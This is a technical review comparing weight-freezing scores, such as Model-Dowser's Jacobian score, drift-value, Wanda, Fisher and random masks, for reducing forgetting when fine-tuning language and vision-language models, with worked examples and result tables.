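Hwang and colleagues tested the method on NVILA-Lite-2B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, training the last 20 layers of each language component with an update ratio of 0.1. They compared it with full fine-tuning, SPIDER and three merging methods, which fine-tune a model and then combine it with the original. DARE discards a random share of the weight changes and scales up the rest to compensate. Model Grafting trains a mask on the new task to choose which changes to keep. ModelTailor chooses which changes to keep by estimating each weight's importance.

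The table shows the results for ImageNet-R, where retention and acquisition are both accuracies. Retention is the average accuracy on the six source benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Retention, NVILA | Acquisition, NVILA | Retention, LLaVA | Acquisition, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.3 | 22.2 | 61.0 | 16.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 21.7 | 92.3 | 29.2 | 89.7 |
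| DARE | 21.5 | 92.4 | 28.0 | 89.8 |
| Model Grafting | 26.1 | 90.0 | 60.7 | 67.3 |
| ModelTailor | 33.4 | 80.3 | 41.6 | 84.3 |
| SPIDER | 45.1 | 91.9 | 48.4 | 89.3 |
| Model-Dowser | 58.8 | 90.3 | 57.4 | 88.8 |

Model-Dowser kept most of the model's old ability but lost one or two points on the new task. DARE's results are almost identical to those of full fine-tuning, probably because enlarging the surviving changes reproduces the fine-tuned model's behaviour, including its forgetting. Merging methods in general did reasonably well when the researchers trained only the last 4 to 16 layers, but did much worse as training extended to earlier layers.

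Model-Dowser had the highest H-score for both models on all four target tasks. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.9 points (LLaVA on IconQA) to 10.7 points (NVILA on ImageNet-R).

Some of these wins come from better captions rather than better retention. When LLaVA learned to caption COCO images, retention was 59.1 with Model-Dowser, 59.2 with SPIDER and 57.3 with full fine-tuning, but Model-Dowser's captions scored 123.6, against 103.1 for SPIDER and 100.0 for full fine-tuning. The pattern was the same on Flickr30k, where both sparse methods scored 58.9 for retention.

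Full fine-tuning on IconQA left NVILA at or near zero on four of the six source benchmarks, but it still scored 78.0 on the English version of MMBench, almost the same as before. MMBench and this version of IconQA are both multiple-choice, so the model may have lost its tendency to give free-form answers more than its ability to understand images. Fine-tuning with Model-Dowser prevented the collapse. NVILA then scored 71.2 on questions about text in images, compared with 0.0 after full fine-tuning.

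SPIDER trains about half of the candidate weights and Model-Dowser trains a tenth, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Training a random tenth of the weights gave an H-score of 68.0 on ImageNet-R with all 28 of NVILA's layers trainable, well above SPIDER's 60.5 with 20 layers trainable. Much of Model-Dowser's lead over SPIDER therefore probably comes from training fewer weights.

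The H-score also depends on the learning rate. For LLaVA on ImageNet-R, cutting the learning rate to a quarter of the standard rate raised full fine-tuning's H-score from 44.0 to 66.2 with almost no loss of acquisition, while Model-Dowser's rose from 69.7 to 71.1. At five times the standard rate, full fine-tuning fell to 9.7, SPIDER to 19.5 and Model-Dowser only to 61.4. The mask's clearest benefit is making a high learning rate much less destructive. All three methods did best at the lowest rate tested, so an even lower one might further narrow the gap between full fine-tuning and Model-Dowser.

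Hwang's group also trained LLaVA on the same five subjects as in the AWARe test, one after another. At the end, average accuracy on the five was 66.6 with Model-Dowser, 60.0 with MoELoRA (a LoRA method for continual learning) and 54.7 with full fine-tuning. The score for the model's original abilities fell from 63.9 to 61.2 with both Model-Dowser and MoELoRA, and to 40.2 with full fine-tuning. In this test, the mask therefore did better than MoELoRA only at learning and remembering the five subjects.

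### Drift-value

Aguilar also estimates disturbance, but drift-value assumes that the unknown change from training has the same size δ for every weight and goes up or down at random, independently of the other weights. This assumption is meant to approximate optimisers such as Adam, which even out their step sizes.

Let r_i be the factor by which later computation scales a change in output feature y_i. Changing W_ij by ±δ then changes the model's output by a magnitude of δ · r_i · |x_j|.

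To combine many weights, take the expected square of the total. Suppose two weights would move the same output by 0.3 and 0.4. With random signs, the total is 0.7 in size half the time and 0.1 the other half, so its average square is (0.49 + 0.01)/2 = 0.25. This equals 0.3² + 0.4². The cross terms cancel, just as they do in the Hutchinson estimator, and the expected squared disturbance is

δ² · Σ r_i² · x_j²

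Since δ is the same for every weight, it doesn't affect the ranking. Averaging the input over the calibration data gives

drift-value = r_i² · E[x_j²]

where E is the average. Weight magnitude has dropped out because the size of the change no longer depends on it. Averaging the two factors separately is a further approximation, which fails to the extent that a feature's input and its later effect rise and fall together.

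Model-Dowser finds the sensitivity by sending gradients back from the model's final output. Aguilar looks only as far as the output of the same feed-forward block, where a formula can replace the backward pass. For hidden feature h_j of the gated block described earlier, with gate row g_j, up row u_j and down column d_j, the scores are:

- For a weight in row j of the up matrix that reads input k: E[SiLU(g_j · x)²] · ‖d_j‖² · E[x_k²]
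- For the matching weight in the gate matrix: E[(SiLU′(g_j · x) · (u_j · x))²] · ‖d_j‖² · E[x_k²], where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU
- For any weight in column j of the down matrix: E[h_j²]

All these quantities come from the weights and one forward pass. In the down matrix, every weight in a column has the same score, so the mask freezes whole columns, apart from ties at the cutoff. Aguilar freezes all the attention weights and uses drift-value only to choose among the feed-forward weights.

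Because the formula stops at the end of the block, it treats every direction in the residual stream as equally important, although later blocks may respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others.

The assumption of independent signs is also questionable. On a single training example, the gradient for W_ij is the gradient for y_i times x_j. If every weight takes an equal step against its gradient, all the weights in a row push y_i the same way on that example. With 1,000 inputs of equal size, the combined effect is 1,000 times that of one weight, compared with roughly 32 times if the signs were random. On unrelated source text, the effects should cancel more. Correlated signs make drift-value a poor forecast of total damage, but they affect the ranking less, since weights with active inputs and influential outputs still cause larger disturbances.

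### Five scores on one layer

A small example shows where the scores disagree. Take a layer with two input features and two output features:

W = [[2, 0.1], [0.5, 1]]

The inputs have norms of 0.1 and 3. The model's output has sensitivities of 0.2 and 4 to the two output features, and the source loss has gradients of 1 and 0.01 with respect to them. To keep the arithmetic simple, these values are for a single example, and drift-value uses the same sensitivities as the Jacobian score. The units don't matter, because each score's values are compared only with each other. The mask freezes two of the four weights, shown in bold.

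| Weight | Magnitude | Wanda | Jacobian score | Drift-value | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w11 = 2 | **2** | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | **0.01** |
| w12 = 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.3** | 0.06 | **0.36** | **9** |
| w21 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | **0.2** | 0.16 | 0.000001 |
| w22 = 1 | **1** | **3** | **12** | **144** | 0.0009 |

Magnitude scoring freezes w11, the largest weight, even though its input is close to zero. Wanda freezes w12 instead. That weight is a twentieth of the size of w11, but its input is 30 times as strong, so it gets a higher score.

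The Jacobian score selects w21 instead of w12. The output is 20 times as sensitive to the second output feature as to the first, which outweighs w21's weaker input. Drift-value switches back to w12 because it doesn't depend on weight size, and the Jacobian score ranked w21 higher only because w21 is five times as large as w12. Drift-value's mask matches Wanda's here by coincidence, since Wanda's score doesn't include the effect of later layers.

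The Fisher score leaves w22 trainable, even though w22 affects the output far more than any other weight. The second output feature strongly affects the output, but in a direction that barely changes the loss on this example. It might raise all the logits together or shift probability between two wrong answers. Leaving w22 trainable is the right choice if the source data represents everything worth keeping, but otherwise changing it may damage behavior that the data doesn't cover.

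The choice between the Jacobian score and drift-value depends on how training will move the weights. The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) disturbance when the two trainable weights change with random signs.

| Mask | Trained weights | Output change if each moves by 0.1 | Output change if each moves by 10% of its size | Loss change if each moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | w12, w21 | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.30 |
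| Wanda, drift-value | w11, w21 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Jacobian score | w11, w12 | 0.060 | 0.007 | 0.30 |
| Fisher | w21, w22 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.003 |

The drift-value mask changes the model's output least if all the weights move by the same amount, and the Jacobian-score mask changes it least if they move in proportion to their size. The Fisher mask changes the output most, although it changes the source loss least.

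### Should a score survive rescaling?

Multiplying row u_j of the up matrix by c and dividing column d_j of the down matrix by c leaves a gated block's behaviour unchanged, as explained earlier. The rescaling affects the scores as follows:

| Score | Weight in the up matrix | Weight in the down matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | × c | ÷ c |
| Wanda | × c | unchanged |
| Jacobian score | unchanged | unchanged |
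| Gradient × weight | unchanged | unchanged |
| Memory Aware Synapses | ÷ c | × c |
| Drift-value | ÷ c² | × c² |
| Fisher | ÷ c² | × c² |

In the up matrix, the weight is multiplied by c, but the output's sensitivity to the weighted sum u_j · x is divided by c because the matching down column is c times smaller. These changes cancel in the Jacobian score. In the down matrix, the weight is divided by c and its input is multiplied by c, so the score is again unchanged. Since every weight keeps its score, the rescaling doesn't change the Jacobian mask however the weights are grouped for ranking, which isn't true of Wanda's mask.

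This is a weaker argument for the Jacobian score than it seems, because the two models behave identically only until training starts and so may need different masks. Adam's steps barely depend on the scale of the gradients. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the optimiser, shows that any constant multiplying the gradients cancels when Adam divides their running average by the square root of the running average of their squares. A weight four times as large therefore doesn't take steps four times as large.

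Suppose a weight of 0.5 in the up matrix has an input of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. Its Jacobian score is 0.5, and an Adam step of 0.001 moves the output by 0.001. Rescaling with c = 4 raises the weight to 2 and lowers the sensitivity to 0.25. The Jacobian score is still 0.5, but the same step now moves the output by 0.00025. For a weight in the matching down column, the step has four times as much effect as before. A score meant to measure the risk from training should reflect this shift from one matrix to the other, as Memory Aware Synapses and drift-value do, unlike the Jacobian score.

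Plain gradient descent doesn't restore the invariance. Its steps are proportional to the gradient, which shrinks by a factor of c in the up matrix, so updates to that matrix move the output c² times less. The Jacobian score would measure the disturbance correctly only if each weight's steps were proportional to its size.

Assuming equal steps is also a simplification. According to *Adam*, steps get smaller when the gradient is noisy relative to its average, so a weight whose gradient on the target data often changes sign moves less than one whose gradient is consistent. A score computed only from source data cannot predict this difference.

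Low-precision storage can instead make large weights less important to freeze. In the common 16-bit format bf16, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, and an update smaller than half the gap is lost to rounding. Aguilar estimates that at a learning rate of 0.0001, typical updates have no effect on weights above about 0.031, which make up 35.2% of the feed-forward weights in Qwen3-1.7B. In ordinary bf16 training, the largest weights may barely move even without a mask, so a score that prioritises them fills part of the mask with weights that rounding already protects. Aguilar's main tests avoid this by rounding up or down at random, which preserves small updates on average.

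Hwang's group tested their score without the Jacobian factor but not without the magnitude factor, so their results can't show whether weight magnitude helps. The closest evidence comes from Aguilar's language-model tests, where freezing by input activity alone gave a retention of 0.492 and freezing by Wanda score, which also uses weight magnitude, gave 0.458. This comparison gives no sign that the magnitude factor helps, though the two masks froze slightly different numbers of weights in each matrix.

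## Which score preserves most, and how far does it beat a random mask?

Freezing weights at random also reduces forgetting, because only weights that change can cause it. A score is therefore worth computing only if its mask preserves more than a random mask that freezes the same number of weights.

### What chance achieves

Half fine-tuning (HFT), which Hui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses no score. In every block, it freezes two of the four attention matrices, chosen at random. Of a block's three feed-forward matrices, it freezes either one or two, with the number split evenly between blocks at random, so about half of the weights stay fixed overall.

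In Yamaguchi and colleagues' language tests, HFT cut the loss of English chat performance from 34.1% to 18.0% for the smaller OLMo 2 model and from 32.3% to 15.1% for the larger one. Freezing a random half of the columns in each matrix did almost as well, with losses of 18.2% and 16.0%, so it prevented about half of the forgetting.

It doesn't seem to matter much whether a random mask freezes whole matrices or single weights. Aguilar tried both on Qwen3-1.7B, freezing all the attention weights and half of the feed-forward weights. Retention was 0.474 with random matrices and 0.471 with random single weights.

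Hwang and colleagues compared Model-Dowser's Jacobian score with random masks at five update ratios, using three random masks at each. The table shows the results for NVILA-Lite-2B on ImageNet-R with all 28 layers trainable.

| Weights trained | Retention, random | Retention, Model-Dowser | H-score, random | H-score, Model-Dowser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5 | 56.6 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| 25% | 49.0 | 53.0 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
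| 50% | 39.2 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 62.7 |
| 75% | 25.6 | 35.5 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| 90% | 20.4 | 24.9 | 33.4 | 39.2 |

Full fine-tuning had a retention of 13.8 and an H-score of 24.0. Acquisition was between 90.5 and 92.6 in every run, so the differences in H-score come almost entirely from retention.

With 10% of the weights trainable, the setting Hwang's group use in most tests, Model-Dowser retained 42.8 points more than full fine-tuning, and a random mask retained 40.7 points more. About 95% of the benefit therefore came from freezing nine tenths of the weights, regardless of which ones. On the captioning task, Model-Dowser's lead in H-score at 10% was only 0.5 points for NVILA and 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

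The lead is small when only 10% of the weights are trained, because a random mask that freezes the other 90% will, on average, freeze 90% of the important ones too. Aguilar generalizes this to a mask that freezes a fraction f of the weights, which together have a fraction q of the total importance score. A random mask would cover a fraction f of the total score on average, so the gain from choosing the weights should be roughly proportional to q − f. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top 35.2% of feed-forward weights have about 88% of the total drift-value, so q − f is about 0.53. With 90% of the weights frozen, q − f can't exceed 0.10, however good the score is. The argument assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each weight.

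Hwang and colleagues describe all four differences in H-score at 50% as statistically significant, but the p-value for LLaVA on captioning was 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They also appear to have run Model-Dowser only once at each ratio. A t-test comparing that run with the three random masks gives a p-value of about 0.07 for NVILA on ImageNet-R at 10%, so the 1.7-point lead there could be due to chance. The 7.7-point lead at 50% is much harder to explain by chance.

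### Several scores on the same task

Aguilar's experiments with invented facts compare more freezing scores under one protocol than any of the other studies. Each of the 150 facts links a made-up entity to a year, founder, place or count, and the training text states each fact in four ways. To measure acquisition, Aguilar asks about each fact in new words and checks whether the model ranks the right answer above nine wrong answers of the same kind. Guessing would give an acquisition score of 0.1.

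Retention is the lowest of the model's accuracies on three multiple-choice tests, with 200 questions from each. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, while ARC-Easy and SciQ consist of science questions. Each run goes through the facts 40 times, and Aguilar repeated every run with nine random seeds.

Every mask in the comparison freezes all the attention weights and then 35.2% of each feed-forward matrix. One of the scores, RIA (Relative Importance and Activations), also comes from pruning. It divides a weight's size by the totals for its row and its column, adds the two results, and multiplies the sum by the square root of the input's typical size. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, which had a retention of 0.577 before training, were:

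| Frozen weights | Retention | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| None (full fine-tuning) | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention only | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention + random | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention + RIA | 0.429 | 0.990 |
| Attention + Wanda | 0.458 | 0.987 |
| Attention + SSU columns | 0.487 | 0.988 |
| Attention + drift-value | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention + Fisher | 0.511 | 0.989 |

The model learned nearly all the facts in every case, so the retention figures can be compared directly. Aguilar counts a difference as real only if it exceeds both 0.031 (about six questions in 200) and twice its standard error. By that test, drift-value beat the random mask by 0.076, RIA by 0.073 and Wanda by 0.044, while RIA did no better than the random mask. Drift-value also scored 0.015 higher than SSU and 0.009 lower than Fisher, but those differences were too small to count.

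The next table shows drift-value's lead over each alternative on all six models. Differences in bold pass Aguilar's test. The second column shows how much retention each model lost when only attention was frozen.

| Model | Loss with attention frozen | Random | RIA | Wanda | SSU columns | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.353 | **0.152** | **0.108** | **0.105** | **0.034** | 0.013 |
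| Qwen3-8B | 0.313 | **0.099** | **0.048** | 0.082 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.304 | **0.078** | **0.079** | **0.055** | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.221 | **0.076** | **0.073** | **0.044** | 0.015 | −0.009 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.119 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.010 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Drift-value and Fisher did not differ by enough to count on any model here, though they did on one model after 160 passes through the facts. On Qwen3-8B, Wanda trailed by 0.082, but its results varied so much between seeds that this gap fails the test. None of the scores clearly beat a random mask on the last two models, which forgot much less. Qwen3-0.6B forgot little here partly because Aguilar trained it at a fifth of the usual learning rate. At the usual rate, drift-value beat a random mask on that model by 0.070.

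### Why some scores did better

The ranking on Qwen3-1.7B suggests that weight size contributes little. When Aguilar froze the largest weights, retention was 0.017 lower than with a random mask, a difference well within the noise. RIA, which gives input activity less influence than Wanda does, also did about as well as a random mask. Wanda did somewhat better, and input activity alone did better still, at 0.492.

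SSU uses the Wanda score but adds it up over each column, and it retained more than Wanda did (0.487 compared with 0.458). A column has thousands of weights, so the total size of its weights probably varies much less between columns than the size of single weights does. Input activity would then largely determine SSU's ranking, which would explain why its retention was closer to the result for input activity alone than to Wanda's.

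Most of drift-value's benefit also seems to come from input activity. The other half of the score, which estimates how strongly later computation in the block amplifies a change, gave a retention of 0.466 by itself. The combined score gave 0.500 in the same set of runs, which is not clearly better than input activity alone.

Aguilar also tried more elaborate versions. One tracks whether a feature's input and its later effect rise and fall together, which drift-value ignores. Another uses backward passes to estimate how much the model's output probabilities would change. Over 27 seeds, no version beat both Fisher and SSU. With the same calibration text for each, the version based on output probabilities retained 0.513, Fisher 0.516 and drift-value 0.507. On this task at least, estimating disturbance more precisely didn't noticeably improve retention.

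The content of the calibration data also made little difference. Drift-value did as well with random tokens (0.503) as with English prompts (0.500), so the inputs that matter most to the score may be active on almost any text. But the ranking matters beyond the top few percent of weights. When Aguilar froze the top 5% by drift-value and filled the rest of the mask at random, retention was 0.032 lower than with the full ranking.

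### The headroom rule

The more a model forgets, the more a good mask can save. Aguilar turns this into a rule of thumb. Let L be the retention that a model still loses when its attention weights are frozen, and let f be the fraction of feed-forward weights that the mask also freezes. Then:

- a random mask recovers about f × L
- choosing the weights by drift-value recovers about 0.33 × L more

For Qwen3-1.7B, L is 0.577 − 0.356 = 0.221. With f = 0.352, the rule predicts a gain of 0.078 from freezing a random mask and a further 0.072 from choosing the weights by drift value. The measured gains were 0.070 and 0.076, so each step recovered about a third of the loss, leaving about a third unrecovered.

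Aguilar fitted the 0.33 figure to five combinations of model, learning rate and number format, then checked it on ten others. Across all fifteen, the gain from selection ranged from 0.20 to 0.46 of L. It was 0.43 for Qwen3-4B and 0.32 for Qwen3-8B, neither of which was used in the fit. However, three of the five fitted combinations used Qwen3-1.7B and had 87% of the influence on the result. Some link between loss and gain is also unavoidable, since no mask can recover an ability the model never lost.

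The rule is still useful for deciding whether to use a score. A developer can run one round of fine-tuning with attention frozen and measure the loss, L. If L is below about 0.095, the expected gain from drift-value is too small for Aguilar's test to detect, and a random mask will probably do about as well.

The scores ranked in the same order as on Qwen3-1.7B when Aguilar trained DINOv3, an image transformer, to recognise 3D objects from sets of points at ten times the standard learning rate. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 0.728 before training to 0.097 afterwards with only attention frozen. Also freezing 35.2% of each feed-forward matrix raised it to 0.187 with a random mask, 0.212 with RIA, 0.233 with Wanda, 0.344 with SSU and 0.440 with drift-value, although the gap between SSU and drift-value was not clear with only four seeds. Drift-value's gain over the random mask was 0.40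 of the accuracy lost with only attention frozen.

The Jacobian factor in Model-Dowser is also hard to judge, because the captioning test mentioned earlier caused little forgetting. Even full fine-tuning lowered LLaVA's retention only from 61.0 to 57.3, so no score could have shown much of an advantage in preserving old abilities. Removing the Jacobian factor, which leaves a Wanda-style score, lowered the H-score by 2.2 points with 10% of the weights trained, 1.7 with 25% and 0.6 with 50%. Retention fell by only 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 points, and most of the drop in H-score at 10% and 25% came from worse captions. ImageNet-R would have been a better test, because full fine-tuning lowered LLaVA's retention there by more than 30 points.

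The Wanda-style score may have had no advantage over a random mask in this ablation. It reached an H-score of 77.7 with 10% of the weights trained, while random masks reached 79.1 on the same task. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the random masks covered all 32 layers and the Wanda-style mask covered only the last 20. Hwang's group didn't compare the two with the same layers trained.

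### Scoring whole columns

Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared scores while keeping the rest of SSU the same. They adapted the 7-billion-weight model to Igbo, froze half the columns each time, and measured the average loss on eight English tasks.

| Score used to rank columns | Loss on English tasks | AlpacaEval 2 | Translation into Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 3.5% | 26.3 | 37.1 |
| Wanda | 4.0% | 25.0 | 37.1 |
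| SparseGPT | 4.3% | 24.5 | 37.2 |
| Random | 13.5% | 12.5 | 37.3 |
| Magnitude | 17.9% | 8.9 | 36.6 |

The three scores that use source data did far better than a random mask, and the models learned to translate into Igbo about equally well. But the gaps between those three scores are under one percentage point, which is too small to rank them with one trained model for each score.

AlpacaEval 2 again accounts for much of the loss in every row. Without it, the losses are smaller but the overall pattern is the same, with averages over the other seven tasks of 1.2% for Wanda, 6.6% for random columns and 10.1% for magnitude. The choice of source data also made little difference. Replacing the model's original training examples with Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, gave a loss of about 4.3% over all eight tasks.

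The shape of the mask mattered more than the choice among these three scores. When Yamaguchi's group used Wanda to freeze single weights instead of columns, the average loss, calculated from their published scores, was 20.0%. When they used it to freeze rows, the average was 14.5%. Freezing random columns therefore worked better than using Wanda to choose rows or single weights.

This seems to conflict with Aguilar's results, where freezing single weights by Wanda score preserved slightly more than freezing them at random. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared their single-weight mask only with random columns, not with randomly chosen single weights, so we can't tell whether the Wanda score is a poor way to choose weights or whether freezing single weights protects less in this setting.

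### Is magnitude better or worse than chance?

Magnitude did worse than random columns both on the Igbo test and on average across all five languages. Its average chat losses were 23.0% for the smaller model and 21.7% for the larger, compared with 18.2% and 16.0% for random columns.

Liao and colleagues found the opposite when they tested AWARe on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They froze 30% of the rows in each case and averaged accuracy on four sets of questions about images. The original model averaged 61.09.

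| Rows frozen | Old tasks after IconQA | IconQA | Old tasks after captioning | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active | 60.13 | 86.92 | 57.56 | 120.94 |
| Largest weights | 58.51 | 85.51 | 53.52 | 115.19 |
| Mixed score (70% activation, 30% weight size) | 58.69 | 84.66 | 53.90 | 115.24 |
| Random | 49.94 | 86.32 | 49.46 | 116.31 |

Freezing the rows with the largest weights preserved 8.6 points more than a random mask after fine-tuning on IconQA and 4.1 points more after fine-tuning on captioning. Activation scores preserved even more in both cases, but giving weight magnitude a 30% share of the score removed most of activation's advantage.

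SSU freezes columns and trains part of every attention and feed-forward matrix, while AWARe freezes rows, ranked across all layers together, and leaves the feed-forward matrices untouched. The two studies also use different models and target tasks.

The difference between rows and columns may matter most. The weights in a row determine how large its output is, so ranking rows by weight size roughly ranks them by activity. The weights in a column multiply an input from earlier layers, and their size doesn't show how active that input is.

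Column size could even be misleading. The rescaling described earlier makes a hidden feature c times as large and the weights that multiply it c times smaller, without changing the model's behaviour. If very active features are often multiplied by small weights, a magnitude mask will leave those columns trainable and do worse than a random mask. Comparing the total weight in each column with the norm of its input would show whether this happens. Aguilar's results for single weights fall between those of the two studies, as this explanation would suggest. Freezing the largest weights gave retention 0.009 above a random mask with attention trainable and 0.017 below it with attention frozen, and neither difference was clear.

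AWARe does well when it freezes only the most active 1% of rows, averaging 58.4 on the old tasks after IconQA, and this may also help explain magnitude's success. A random 30% mask leaves out about 70% of those crucial rows, so any score that selects most of them will easily beat it, even if it ranks the remaining rows badly. The magnitude mask's result of 58.5 is what we would expect if it froze many of the most active rows and gained little from freezing the others.

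Ranking all the layers together could also have helped the magnitude mask, by concentrating the frozen rows in certain layers. Liao's group tested this only for the activation score. Freezing an equal share of each layer instead lowered retention from 98.4% of the original accuracy to 96.5%, so concentration was not the main reason the activation score worked.

At most, these studies suggest that weight size is an unreliable guide whose usefulness depends on which weights the mask groups together. They agree more closely about activations. Using activations with weight size, or instead of it, preserved more than weight size alone in SSU, AWARe and Aguilar's tests.

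### Comparing results across papers

Three of the studies tested masks that freeze half of the candidate weights, so we can calculate what share of the forgetting each mask prevented. The table compares each result with the same kind of fine-tuning without a mask. In Aguilar's test, attention is frozen both with and without the mask.

| Test | Random half | Half chosen by score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
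| English chat, OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 83% | Wanda, by column |
| English chat, OLMo 2 13B | 50% | 85% | Wanda, by column |
| Invented facts, Qwen3-1.7B | 52% | 73% | Drift-value |
| ImageNet-R, NVILA | 52% | 69% | Jacobian score |
| Captioning, NVILA | 65% | 86% | Jacobian score |
| ImageNet-R, LLaVA | 21% | 36% | Jacobian score |
| Captioning, LLaVA | 51% | 61% | Jacobian score |

Freezing a random half of the weights prevented roughly half of the forgetting in most of these tests, and choosing the weights by a score prevented another 10 to 36 percentage points. Results can be usefully compared within each row, but the table can't show which score is best. The share of forgetting prevented by the Jacobian score alone ranges from 36% to 86% depending on the model and task, and that range is wider than the gap between any two scores in the table.

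The measures of retention also differ. A model that has forgotten everything would still score about 0.25 on Aguilar's tests by guessing, while a model can score zero on some of Hwang's benchmarks just by answering in the wrong format. Yamaguchi et al. average percentage losses across tests, so a test with a low starting score can have a large effect on the result. A higher learning rate also makes full fine-tuning look worse and leaves more loss for any mask to prevent.

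Each of these tests came from the designers of one of the methods compared. SSU, Model-Dowser and AWARe each preserved old abilities best overall in their own designers' tests. The designers chose the tasks, learning rates and baselines, and even fair-minded choices can favour the method they know best.

Fisher information computed on source data is a useful exception because it was only a baseline in the two studies that included it. It had the highest retention in Aguilar's main comparison and the smallest loss in Yamaguchi's test with Igbo, though neither lead was large enough to be sure of. There's no direct evidence of how the Jacobian score ranks against Fisher or drift-value, because Aguilar didn't test it and Hwang's group didn't compare it with either.

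## Why can old abilities fade when the important weights are frozen?

Freezing a weight fixes its value, but training other weights can still change its input. Suppose a frozen weight of 2 multiplies a feature with a value of 3, contributing 6. If training makes each of ten earlier blocks add 0.1 more to that feature, its value rises to 4 and the contribution rises to 8. Each transformer block takes its input from the residual stream, so a change in one block can affect every later block.

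Aguilar sets this out for a neuron in a feed-forward block, meaning one hidden feature together with the weights that produce it. Before the activation function, the neuron's gate value is

a = s · Σ_j w_j g_j h_j

Here w is the neuron's row of the gate matrix, h is the residual stream, g holds the gains of the normalisation layer, and s is the factor by which that layer scales the whole vector. Freezing the row fixes only w. The stream h is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks and the current block's attention part, and training can change any of those outputs.

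Aguilar froze a set of feed-forward neurons (the core) in a language model, trained the other weights, and traced the changes in the core's inputs to their sources. Attention accounted for 49% of the total change, the trainable feed-forward neurons for 27%, and the frozen neurons themselves for 24%. The frozen neurons contributed even though their own weights had not changed, because they received altered inputs and passed on altered outputs.

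If nothing else changed, removing attention's contribution would cut the squared disturbance by 43%. When Aguilar froze attention as well as the core, the loss of retention fell by 57% or 68%, depending on the number format. The larger effect makes sense, because the later blocks then received input that had changed less, so they passed on less disturbance.

### Cutting the paths into the frozen core

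Removing the paths by which changes reach the frozen weights is a direct test of this explanation. In *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, Mobahi and Bartlett (2026) do this with a method called DEFT. They argue that freezing important neurons is not enough, because updates elsewhere shift the activations that reach them. Before training, DEFT sets every weight from a trainable neuron into a frozen one to zero and keeps it there. It leaves connections in the other direction, so the new task can still use old features.

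DEFT chooses its core with HOPE, a pruning framework that gives each neuron a capacity, roughly the size of its outgoing weights times the typical size of its activation. It removes neurons one at a time and freezes those that were the most costly to remove. Aguilar proposes a simpler score, removal-value, which needs no pruning sequence:

removal-value = N · c / (E − c)

A neuron's score is Nc / (E − c), where N is the number of neurons in the layer, c is the neuron's capacity and E is the layer's total capacity. In a layer of four neurons with capacities of 1, 1, 2 and 4, the highest score is 4 × 4 / (8 − 4) = 4 and the lowest is 4 × 1 / (8 − 1) = 0.57. Within a layer, this gives the same ranking as capacity alone, so the formula matters only when comparing neurons across layers.

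Aguilar tested both scores on VGG-8, a small convolutional image classifier. Each network first learned 20 categories from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and then learned to read digits in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table shows accuracy on the old categories, averaged over 20 runs. Digit accuracy was between 80% and 82% in every case.

| Neurons frozen | Core chosen by | Old task, paths cut | Old task, paths open |
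|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Removal-value | 18.54 | 6.67 |
| 40% | DEFT | 13.88 | 6.21 |
| 40% | Random | 5.03 | 7.36 |
| 70% | Removal-value | 57.33 | 5.58 |
| 70% | DEFT | 52.11 | 5.08 |
| 70% | Random | 8.69 | 6.99 |

With the paths cut and 70% of neurons frozen, the core chosen by removal value kept most of the old ability. The original accuracy was probably about 63%, judging by related runs that trained only a new output layer. With the paths open, the same core did slightly worse than a random one.

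Cutting the paths also does harm, because it removes some of the frozen neurons' inputs. A random core with 40% of the neurons scored 5.03% after the cut, about the same as guessing among 20 categories. An isolated core is in effect a pruned network inside a larger one, and it can preserve only what it can compute alone. That probably explains why a score from pruning works well here.

The results with open paths are all close to 5%, so we can't tell from them whether one core was better than another. They also come from training at a high learning rate of 0.01. When Aguilar trained every weight at 0.0005 instead, the network kept 32.56% on the old task and learned the digits just as well. That beat both chosen cores at 40% frozen, even with their paths cut, and only the 70% cores did better. Aguilar did not train a core with open paths at the lower rate, which would have shown whether the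 choice of neurons matters when the inputs change less.

### Why isolation is difficult in a transformer

In a transformer, the residual stream carries changes around any cut between neurons. Aguilar tried DEFT on the image transformer DINOv3, in the test of learning 3D objects described earlier. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 0.728 to 0.044 when the feed-forward connections into the core were cut, and to 0.030 when they were kept. It fell to 0.025 with full fine-tuning, so neither version of DEFT protected much.

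The choice of core also made little difference in language models. On Qwen3-1.7B at half the usual learning rate, retention was 0.405 after full fine-tuning. Freezing 40% of the feed-forward neurons gave 0.448 when they were chosen by removal-value, 0.464 when chosen by DEFT and 0.442 when chosen at random. Freezing attention instead gave about 0.489, calculated from Aguilar's figures, although attention has roughly as many weights as those neurons. Freezing both attention and the removal-value core gave 0.537, compared with 0.577 before training.

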